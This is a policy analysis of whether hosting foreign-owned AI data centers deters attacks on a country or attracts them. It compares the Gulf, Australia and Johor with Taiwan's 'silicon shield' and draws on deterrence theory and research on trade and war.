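# Does hosting critical AI compute protect a country or make it a target?

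## Hosted AI compute and the two claims about it

Hosted AI compute means AI data centers in one country, the host, that mainly serve or belong to companies or governments of another. The owners are mostly American, and some hosts hope that having the data centers will make the United States their protector, willing to come to their defense. Critics argue that data centers that matter to a great power instead give its enemies something worth attacking. The first real case came on March 1, 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East that day.

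### What stands on the site, and whose it is

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Operators give its size in megawatts of electricity. The chips handle training, which builds an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of a 100-megawatt site, which it describes as large but no longer big enough for training the most advanced models. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life and earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Most of the capital goes into chips and servers, which owners replace every three to six years. By December 2025, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts of capacity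 and was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The same study estimates that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. An owner that loses a whole site therefore loses billions of dollars of equipment and, if it has to rebuild from scratch, about two years.

Companies' reasons for building AI compute abroad depend on whether it is for inference or training. Inference benefits from being near users, because distance adds delay. Training can happen almost anywhere, so countries that want to host it have to offer other inducements. Brookings lists the usual ones as abundant energy, quick permits, subsidies and, in the Gulf, sovereign wealth to invest.

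Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips. Use is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the compute in operation, and that all the best-resourced model developers together probably use under half. The rest serves other customers, many of whom rent it through the cloud from another country, which is why *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

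Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi, shows how many parties one site can involve. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* describes a one-gigawatt cluster inside a campus planned for up to five gigawatts. The Emirates supply land and energy, and the participants are the Emirati company G42, the Japanese investor SoftBank and four American firms: OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. A missile strike there would violate Emirati territory, destroy property belonging to foreign companies and cut off customers who might be anywhere.

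### How much of it stands outside the United States

Less AI compute is hosted outside the United States than talk of a global buildout suggests. According to the newest count, from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The count relies on customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026. *The Compute Coalition* similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute.

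The 18% is an upper limit for hosted AI compute outside China because it includes machines that local firms own and use themselves. Most of the world's AI compute is also spread beyond a few giant campuses. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the roughly 60 largest sites, including those still under construction in July 2026, have capacity equal to about 27% of deployed AI compute.

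A protector that keeps roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute at home can lose any one foreign site and carry on. To become indispensable, a host must either hold much more compute than any host does now or supply something the protector cannot easily find elsewhere, such as money or quickly available electricity.

### The claim that hosting protects

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. A country can do this by threatening harm that outweighs the attacker's gain (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail or achieve little (deterrence by denial). In extended deterrence, a protector threatens to respond to an attack on another country. Small states usually seek this protection through treaties and bases, and the protective claim is that hosting AI data centers can bring it too.

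Steven Cook, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the protection claim most boldly in *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026), a column published a week before the Iranian strikes. He accepts that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar want AI to replace oil and gas income, but argues that they also want American protection. In his account, Washington is set on beating China in AI, and if the three states become critical partners of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in that contest, the United States will guarantee their security without a formal promise. Their adversaries will become Washington's, and no rival will dare to interfere with them. "AI is the mother of all insurance policies," he wrote. He also thinks the Gulf rulers expect to keep trading with China, reasoning that the United States needs them too much to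 object.

Cook's precedent is Al Udeid, an air base about 25 miles from Doha that Qatar built in the mid-1990s to attract American forces. The emir had recently overthrown his father and then put down an attempt to reverse the coup, and a few years earlier Saudi and Qatari troops had fought at a border post. American forces began to use the base after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and by 2003 Washington had moved most of its forces in Saudi Arabia to Qatar. Cook reasons that with thousands of American service members in Qatar, neither resentful relatives nor neighbors would threaten the emir.

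The precedent is weaker than it looks because Al Udeid housed soldiers, whose deaths would put pressure on any American president, while a data center houses mainly machines. The base therefore doesn't show whether machines can serve as a tripwire, a small presence that draws the protector into a war when someone attacks it. The base also didn't keep Qatar out of danger. As American forces gathered in the region before the war, Semafor noted that Iran had struck Doha the previous June. It called the idea of AI as protection untested, and said the security assurances Qatar and Saudi Arabia had recently won from Washington arguably owed more to traditional lobbying than to investment pledges.

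The Australian version claims less. *Stability, alliances and renewables* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's journal The Strategist, proposes that Australia become a trusted computing hub for its allies, a "silicon spine". The name plays on the "silicon shield", the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters a Chinese attack or would bring foreign help if one came. The article says a hub would give Australia economic relevance and some influence over the rules for AI, through conditions of use and a seat in standard-setting, but it doesn't argue outright that the servers would keep Australia from being attacked. In March 2026, The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* restated the case for leverage and called for AI training as well as data centers in Australia. *The Compute Coalition* finds no major publicly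 known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia yet, and Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* says almost all the country's data center infrastructure hosts foreign-owned inference capacity.

Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, makes a third argument in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), under the heading "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases". He writes that as the United States withdraws some of its troops from the Middle East, American-backed data centers and cloud controls are taking over the quiet signaling that bases used to do. His main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024, which came with an American board seat and pushed G42 to unwind its ties with the Chinese supplier Huawei.

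This argument differs from Cook's in who depends on whom. Cook needs the United States to depend on the Gulf, while McKinley describes arrangements under which the Gulf depends on the United States, because Washington can audit the facilities, attach license conditions to the chips and withdraw access. That control gives the United States influence over the Gulf states, but it does not by itself give the United States a reason to fight for them. McKinley himself calls the Gulf sites "both targets and instruments of power".

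Better support for Cook comes from people who regard American entanglement as a risk. Brookings warns that if training clusters, which are slow and costly to replace, become concentrated abroad, the United States might make additional security commitments to defend them. But it adds in the same paper that AI infrastructure is unlikely ever to become as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan. The comparison with oil, which did give the Gulf a central place in American foreign policy, is limited for a similar reason. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that there is no single place where one state can capture compute, because it depends on chips, software and energy as well as data centers, and the Gulf controls only some of these.

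### The claim that hosting attracts attack

The opposing claim also assumes that the machines matter to the protector, but concludes that hosting them makes a country a target. If losing the machines would hurt the protector, its enemy gains by destroying them.

The sites are also easy targets. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes sprawling complexes that an adversary can find and strike, and that rely on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling or transformers, without reaching the chips. Brookings adds that reinforced buildings and air defenses exist but are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, so no agreement with the host can guarantee the sites' physical safety.

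Geography makes this worse for hosts. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that most American and Chinese data centers will be inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A host's territory doesn't offer that protection. An enemy that would never bomb Virginia may be willing to bomb an American company's building in a small state near its own borders, because it could hurt the United States at lower risk. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* criticizes a loosening of chip export rules for the Emirates because it encourages companies to build critical infrastructure on a geopolitical fault line, "within easy range of drone and missile strikes".

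In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh reports that advisers in Gulf governments now ask whether alignment with Washington made them safer or made them a target. He leans toward the second view, writing that Iran hit Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia less hard than the Emirates, which had been closer to Israel and the United States. But this comparison reflects each state's whole foreign policy, including the Emirates' intelligence ties with Israel, so it cannot isolate the effect of the data centers. A Gulf state with American bases and no data centers would also have had reason to worry.

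### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

- Does hosting make war on the host less likely?
- Once a war has begun, does hosting make the site a target?
- Does hosting make a protector more likely to fight for the host?

Cook is confident that the protector would defend the host and infers that hosting makes war less likely. That follows only if the adversary believes the protector would intervene and cares whether it does. The Lowy Institute's description of exposed cooling units bears only on what would happen to the site in wartime. A host's servers could make an invasion less likely, be among the first things hit if one came anyway, and then bring the protector in. Equally, an enemy might bomb the data center and the protector, which has other data centers, might send only an air defense battery.

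### The attacker's calculation

A simple inequality helps to keep the claims apart. An attacker strikes if

B > C + pR + D

Here B is the attacker's gain from the damage, and C is the cost of carrying out the strike. The chance of retaliation is p, and R is the harm retaliation would do to the attacker, so pR is the expected punishment. D is what the attacker itself loses when the compute is destroyed, for instance because the attacker's companies rent time on it.

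The protective claim is that hosting raises p, because it gives the protector a reason to respond, and perhaps also raises D. The opposing claim is that hosting raises B. Both can be true, so whether hosting protects a country depends on which effect is larger. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| | Without the data center | With the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the attack (B) | 10 | 16 |
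| Cost of the strike (C) | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of retaliation (p) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cost of retaliation (R) | 30 | 30 |
| Attacker's own loss (D) | 0 | 0 |
| Total expected cost (C + pR + D) | 11 | 14 |
| Result | No attack | Attack |

As its advocates promise, hosting made retaliation more likely, which raised the expected cost of attacking from 11 to 14. The host is still worse off, because the attacker's gain rose by 6 and the cost by only 3. To deter the attacker, p would have to exceed about 0.47, the point at which 2 + 30p equals 16. A D above 2 would also deter the attacker, so it matters whether a potential attacker uses the machines. Air defenses provide deterrence by denial, raising C or, if they stop some of the missiles, lowering B.

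The inequality applies both to starting a war and to hitting one building during it, but with different values. Before a war, the attacker has to consider the protector's whole possible response. Once the protector is already bombing the attacker, only the extra punishment for hitting the data center counts. If the strike adds 0.1 to the chance of a further response whose harm to the attacker is 30, the total falls to 5, far below a gain of 16. A data center could therefore help prevent a war but still be an attractive target if one starts.

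Real governments do not always calculate this carefully. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of p, so a protector that fully intends to fight will not deter an attacker that expects it to stay out. Leaders who have just lost commanders or cities may strike in anger, with little thought of gain. Domestic politics can push in either direction. A ruler who needs a visible blow against the United States may value destroying an American data center far more than its military importance warrants, while another may hold back because the public is tired of war.

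## Taiwan's chips as a deterrent, and how data centers differ

The hope that data centers can protect a country is based on an older argument that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, chiefly through Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. If the chips have done little to protect Taiwan, data centers are unlikely to do more for other countries, because they are easier to replace.

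### The silicon shield since 2000

The journalist Craig Addison coined the phrase "silicon shield". Asia Times traces it to a 2000 article in which he argued that the United States would defend Taiwan militarily. Later writers put more weight on China's own need for Taiwanese chips. The idea therefore combines two claims. The restraint claim is that China will hold back for fear of losing chips it needs. The rescue claim is that foreign powers, above all the United States, would step in to save their own supply. Because these claims concern different governments, evidence for one does little to support the other.

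Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued for restraint on CNN in August 2022, saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil in both China and Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2022).

Taiwan still dominates the production of advanced chips. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's semiconductors but has 90% to 92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* likewise estimates that Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI requires. The often-repeated claim that Taiwan makes 60% of the world's semiconductors probably counts only chips made under contract for other firms.

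China's dependence on those chips has changed fast. In 2020, Chinese factories made only 6% of the semiconductors that China used, according to a report cited in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021). A year later, Chinese companies imported more than $100 billion in chips from Taiwan. American export controls have since cut China off from most of the advanced ones. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's seven-nanometer process, which is good enough for AI, until November 19, 2026. New US rules then ended a procedure that had let TSMC check and clear certain Chinese designs itself. TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer has an American license, which generally leaves Chinese designers with much older processes.

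China still depends indirectly on TSMC for some of its advanced computing. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that Washington has cleared the sale of one model, the H200, to about ten Chinese companies. Other Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad. But China would lose much less advanced computing by wrecking TSMC today than it would have when Liu gave his interview.

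### Have the chips restrained China?

China did not invade Taiwan in the half century before Addison wrote, when Taiwan had no such hold on the world's chip supply, and it has not invaded since. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, call China's past restraint "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that China lacked the forces for a quick and decisive conquest. When several causes would each have been enough, nobody can tell from the lack of an invasion whether the chips helped deter one.

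Chips also may not matter much to Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Sherry Hsiao argues that China wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit, and that President Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to unification. She points to a proposal by Chinese regulators to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC (also covered in Shilov (2026), *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*). Hsiao takes this as evidence that Xi is not after the factories. The proposal also weakens the claim that fear of losing TSMC restrains Beijing, because a government willing to give up the company's services in peacetime is unlikely to avoid a war to keep them.

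Losing Taiwan's chips would also be a small part of the harm a war would do to China. McKinney and Harris list other likely consequences, including a long struggle to control 23.5 million people, sanctions and perhaps nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea. They write that none of the punishments they propose would be enough on its own. A war with the United States would do far more harm than any of these punishments. A leader willing to risk all that would probably not be deterred by the loss of chips.

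Defenders of the shield can answer that even small losses matter when the decision is close. If Beijing came to believe that the United States would stay out, it would expect less military punishment, and economic losses would make up a larger share of the harm it expected. That is a fair reply, but it means the chips deter only alongside other deterrents. It also assumes a government that weighs its losses. A defense of TSMC's overseas expansion in the Taipei Times (2025) conceded that no supply chain can guarantee that Beijing's leaders are rational. McKinney and Harris are less worried, noting that Beijing has put up with the status quo before and has other goals, such as economic growth and stability at home, that a badly judged conquest would endanger.

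### Would the chips bring American help?

American interest in Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. In June 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded, President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait between Taiwan and mainland China to discourage an amphibious attack. In the 1990s, when the company was still young, President Bill Clinton sent two carrier groups to the region. McKinney and Harris don't mention chips when they explain the American interest. They argue that a Chinese takeover would end a successful democracy and strengthen China's position in East Asia. So chips can at most add to a commitment that the United States has for other reasons. A state that hosts data centers but doesn't give the United States such reasons cannot expect the same treatment.

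The addition may still be large, and it has grown with AI. Hsiao counts 150 suppliers in Taiwan behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, and notes that OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. In November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington cannot win the AI contest with China without Taiwan. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson responded by praising Taiwan's economy, public health and democracy, and by welcoming another $100 billion that TSMC has promised to invest in the United States, bringing the total to $265 billion. Welcoming chip factories in Arizona does not commit the United States to defending the ones in Taiwan.

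Some Americans oppose any such promise. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify going to war with a nuclear-armed China. He worries that the company's American investments could come to look like "a large bribe" for military protection. His argument is about what Washington should do, but it also suggests that chips do influence American policy, since he would otherwise have little to warn against.

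The American stake in Taiwan will shrink if the United States comes to depend less on its chips. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, a target Taiwan called impossible in February 2026. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected an earlier proposal by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to split chip production evenly between the two countries. Hsiao doubts that new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches its decisive stage. If she is right, the claim that the United States would come to Taiwan's rescue is at its strongest now and will weaken as those factories open.

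### What research on trade and war finds

The silicon shield is a special case of an old theory that trade prevents war by making it expensive. Scholars have not settled whether it is true. IGCC's *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security* reports that some find that interdependence brings cooperation, others conflict, and others a mixture. The article adds that most studies are limited because they use total imports and exports of finished goods, while much of today's trade is in parts that cross several borders before assembly.

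Two rival ideas explain much of the disagreement. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argues that an invader gains less from conquest when production is spread over many countries, because it captures only one stage of it. Dale Copeland argues in his trade-expectations theory that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. A heavily dependent state that expects to lose access has a reason to fight before its position gets worse. The standard example is Japan, which relied on imported oil and seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia after facing an American embargo in 1941.

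Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten try to settle the matter by looking at what states trade instead of how much. In their account, ordinary trade is a weak deterrent. Russia exported large amounts of energy but still invaded Ukraine, and then found other buyers. A chokepoint, an essential input that only one firm or country can supply, is different. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines need German light sources and optics. Chip designers rely mostly on American software, and the factories need Japanese chemicals.

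Pham and Scholten therefore correct the usual account of Taiwan. They argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would encourage an invasion, because China could seize them and jump to the technological frontier. But the factories depend on a foreign network, which makes them less useful to an invader. They call this network the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. ASML and TSMC have reportedly also prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

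Their peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the theory by examining whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The study concludes that complex supply chains on the whole promote peace, and that moving production home can unintentionally undermine it.

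This is better evidence than the absence of a war over Taiwan, but the method finds patterns across cases and does not measure how much a chokepoint lowers the chance of war. Few past crises involved anything as concentrated as advanced chipmaking, and the study illustrates its mechanism with Taiwan, where other deterrents were also operating. Chokepoints seem to make war more damaging to the attacker, but a determined leader may still go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine even though it depended on Western chips and aircraft parts as well as on energy customers.

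### How dependence wears away

Pham and Scholten think American policy is weakening the deterrent they describe. Export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and once China has replaced foreign inputs, it has less to lose from a war. Subsidies for American chip factories reduce what the United States would lose. Each government acts sensibly on its own, but together they reduce the dependence that made both cautious. Pham and Scholten accept that controls buy time, since credible estimates put a working Chinese rival to ASML's machines no earlier than 2030. They prefer looser controls because they assume, as they state openly, that the danger of war is spread over the long term rather than concentrated in the next few years.

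Copeland's theory supports a grimmer reading of the same facts, because a China that still needs foreign chips and sees its access closing is in the position he considers dangerous. An invader could not keep Taiwan's factories running, as it could oil fields, but it could still destroy them. As long as China and the United States both relied on TSMC, its destruction would have hurt both. The more the United States shuts China out, the greater the American share of the damage would be. CSET's *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), an article by Sam Bresnick and Aidan Powers-Riggs, links the changing calculations around Taiwan to the AI rivalry between the two countries.

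Economic leverage has faded this way before. In 1861, the Confederate states held back their cotton, expecting the shortage to force Britain to take their side in the American Civil War. Britain stayed out, and its mills turned to India and Egypt. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that leverage decays once it makes customers adapt. It adds that the lesson applies only partly to Taiwan, whose customers have less reason to look elsewhere because Taiwan supplies its product rather than deliberately withholding it. That distinction has weakened since the article appeared in April, because Taiwan's main chipmaker now withholds advanced chips from Chinese customers on Washington's orders.

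Taiwanese defenders also reply that factories abroad make TSMC more valuable. Taipei Times (2025) argues that if the company spreads production but keeps its research in Taiwan, it stops being a single point of failure and becomes a trusted partner. This may well be good for TSMC and its customers, but it falls short as a defense of the shield, which depended on Taiwan being a single point of failure. The article attributes Taiwan's real protection to its democracy, alliances and armed forces. A similar reply in Taipei Times (2026) dismissed the worry about a weakening shield as outdated. It was responding to the American columnist Jim Geraghty, who had found the move of chipmaking to the United States "slightly ominous" for Taiwan.

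### Broken Nest: a prize to capture or a loss to fear

In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris extended the shield argument by proposing that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They thought the American threat to fight for Taiwan was losing credibility as China's forces grew, so they looked for a punishment that needed no American troops. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

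To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that would be triggered once an invasion was confirmed, so that no frightened official could stop it. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and cut off other chip exports to China. Taiwan could also prepare to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland. They aimed to make the island "unwantable", a word they adapted from Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back just then.

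The plan could deter Beijing in two ways. First, China could not capture working factories. That would deter only an invader that came for the factories, and Hsiao gives good reasons to think China would not be invading for them. Second, Chinese industry would have to go without TSMC's chips. This could deter an invader with any motive, but only if it relies on the chips, so the threat made more sense in 2021 than it does now that American rules already deny China some of them.

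The article's own precedent supports this reading. In the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Such a threat works best against a country that already buys the resource, because that country has a supply to lose and can keep it by not invading. Germany needed the ore, and Sweden went on selling it for most of the war.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying TSMC would weaken the island's defense in the middle of a war, because Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. It argues instead for an embargo on chip sales to China, which could deny China the chips without destroying TSMC.

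Broken Nest also gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan, because the more certain it is that an invasion will destroy the factories, the less an American president can save by intervening. Liu's warning that the factories would stop working has the same drawback. McKinney and Harris accepted it, since their plan was meant to deter China without an American war. But the popular version of the silicon shield requires China to believe that the chips would be gone within hours and the United States to believe that there would still be something to fight for, and both can't be true.

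### How a data center compares with a chip factory

A data center's ability to deter an attack in the same way depends first on whether the attacker uses what it produces. Chinese industry relied on Taiwanese chips for decades. A state hostile to the United States usually gets little from an American company's data center, because sanctions or export controls keep it from becoming a major customer. Its own loss from a strike, D in the attacker's calculation, is then close to zero.

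Advanced chip factories and very large data centers both take years to replace, so the gap in replacement time is smaller than one might expect. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024, with help from its engineers and suppliers in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) gives a timeline for a very large data center site in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Workers began clearing land in June 2023. The first two buildings were running within 18 months, by December 2024, and the other eight within 40 months, by October 2026. The whole site draws 473 megawatts and cost about $17.9 billion.

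The larger difference is that data centers are easier to rebuild. A company with money, land and electricity can order the contents of a data center from suppliers that serve the whole industry. A chip factory needs machines that only ASML makes and know-how that engineers build up over decades. Data centers also depend on chip factories, which do not depend on data centers in the same way. Replacing a destroyed data center would require new chips, most of them from Taiwan, so destroying TSMC's factories would slow the construction and repair of data centers everywhere.

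Operators can also move work out of a data center quickly. If they have spare capacity and copies of the data elsewhere, they can redirect users' requests to another site within minutes and restart a training run from its last saved copy. But some laws require data to stay in a country, and a company short of chips may have no room at its other sites. Moving chip production is much harder, because engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturer's process. Switching from TSMC to Samsung, the only alternative McKinney and Harris saw for cutting-edge designs, means reworking the design and testing it again.

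AI compute is also far less concentrated than advanced chip production. Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, while any single host outside the United States and China has only part of the remaining 18% of AI compute. No host of data centers is a chokepoint by Pham and Scholten's test, which is whether anyone else can supply the same thing.

Capture is the one respect in which a data center may be a more tempting target than a chip factory. A seized factory stops working when foreign suppliers and engineers leave, but seized AI chips keep working as long as they have power and cooling, and soldiers could load the servers onto trucks. Epoch AI estimates that the Johor site has as much computing power as 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be a gain for a country that cannot buy them freely. Still, the owner could erase its models and cut off software support,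 and the hardware would be out of date within a few years. A country is unlikely to start a war for $18 billion of aging equipment, but an army that invaded for other reasons would probably take it.

Little of the case for the silicon shield applies to data centers. The claim that dependence restrains an attacker holds only where the attacker itself relies on the data center. The claim that a protector would come to the rescue is weaker than in Taiwan's case, because the protector can move its work elsewhere and already keeps most of its compute at home. A threat to blow up the servers would not deter an enemy that wants them destroyed. The objections to the silicon shield all apply fully, especially that great powers tend to replace whatever they depend on, since data centers are easier to replace than chip factories.

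### Johor, where an attacker would lose something of its own

Johor is the best candidate for the exception. It became Malaysia's main data center hub within a few years, helped by land and power that neighboring Singapore lacks. Fortune (2025) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle and the Chinese operator GDS among the companies that announced investments there. KrASIA's *Malaysia's data center boom* adds ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, and DIGITIMES reports that Alibaba's cloud business opened two more data centers in June 2026.

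Since 2022, the United States has barred Chinese companies from importing the most advanced chips, so they reportedly leased computing power in Southeast Asia, where data centers could legally run such chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. A Chinese strike on that building would have destroyed compute that a leading Chinese company was using and could not easily replace. The United States has similar reasons to leave Johor alone, since its own companies have invested so much there.

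Chinese use of Johor makes D positive, but it protects some buildings more than others, because an accurate missile could hit a Microsoft data center and leave Alibaba's standing. The attacker endangers its own computing only if its companies rent space in the same building, or if it attacks something everyone uses, such as a substation or the power grid. An attacker with poor information might also hesitate to hit a building its own side could be using. Epoch AI, for example, does not know who owns the chips at the large Johor site.

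This protection would also weaken during a war, when it was most needed. China would have to expect that, in a war with the United States, Washington would press every supplier to cut off Chinese customers. The prospect of losing Johor's computing gives Beijing one more reason not to start such a war, though a minor one compared with its other losses. Once the war had begun and Chinese customers had lost access, China would have nothing of its own left to protect in American-run data centers.

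The United States is now removing much of it in peacetime. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026. Suppliers now need an American license for any data center in the world that provides companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips by their usual rating. That is a tiny fraction of the large Johor site. Data centers that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. American firms can therefore keep expanding in Johor while Chinese firms there face new limits.

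Some Chinese use will continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, reports that Chinese firms may still rent capacity inside the United States. But Johor's mix of customers is already changing. On November 24, Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix and six related companies, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia told its data centers not to host or serve them. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of one Malaysian project expected that up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity might never be built.

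Malaysia had good commercial reasons to welcome both the United States and China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and both countries were among its largest foreign investors. Any safety Malaysia gained from having both as customers was a side effect that it does not control. If the new rule works as Washington intends, Johor will hold mostly American computing, and China will have less reason to spare it.

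## Whether hosting compute makes an ally more likely to defend the host

An attacker with nothing of its own in a data center has only the protector's response to fear. Advocates of hosting expect it to make that response more likely in five steps: (1) the protector's companies have valuable property in the host country; (2) their government comes to treat that property as a national interest; (3) the government commits itself to defending the host; (4) the attacker believes that commitment; and (5) if the attacker strikes anyway, the protector's forces arrive in time to matter. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

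An attacker's belief that an ally will defend the host can deter an attack, even if the belief is wrong. If an attack does come, an ally can still rescue the host without having promised to.

### Where the links can fail

The ally's companies may not own the computing hardware in the host country. When an Emirati or Saudi firm buys the chips for a site, Nvidia is paid before any attack and can expect to sell the replacements. The American share of the loss could grow in the Emirates, where officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly owned by American investors, according to Just Security.

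A loss to an American company also does not automatically give the United States a reason to fight. Americans are more willing to use troops to defend allies than to secure resources. Verasight's *Americans most back using troops to defend allies under attack* reports a January 2024 poll of 1,000 people, who could choose several answers. It found that 58.9% approved of using troops to protect allies under attack and 19.2% approved of using them to ensure the supply of oil. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* describes an experiment in six countries, in which a formal alliance with the victim raised support for intervention, and did so more in NATO countries. Presidents can act without public enthusiasm, but a host probably still gains more protection from being an ally than from holding something Americans want. None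 of the Gulf hosts has a mutual defense treaty with the United States.

Even a treaty leaves an ally room to stay out of a war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) points out that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its postwar treaties, some of which let each signatory decide how much help is appropriate. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite their alliance. An attacker that knows this history may doubt that a protector will keep a written promise, and has more reason to doubt that it will defend a host without one.

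The last link is especially weak for data centers because a missile can destroy one in minutes, while an invasion takes days and gives reinforcements some chance of arriving in time. Only air defenses already near the site could save the data center. Forces that arrive later may still help the host country by protecting other sites or punishing the attacker.

### What the evidence on tripwires shows

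The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for tripwires in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. His example was West Berlin, where about 7,000 American troops and 5,000 from other allies were stationed deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. They could not have stopped the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he argued that their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to stay out, and that the Soviets would know this and keep away. He expected America to fight partly because the public would be angry and partly to protect its reputation, since a country that let an enemy overrun its own soldiers would look weak everywhere.

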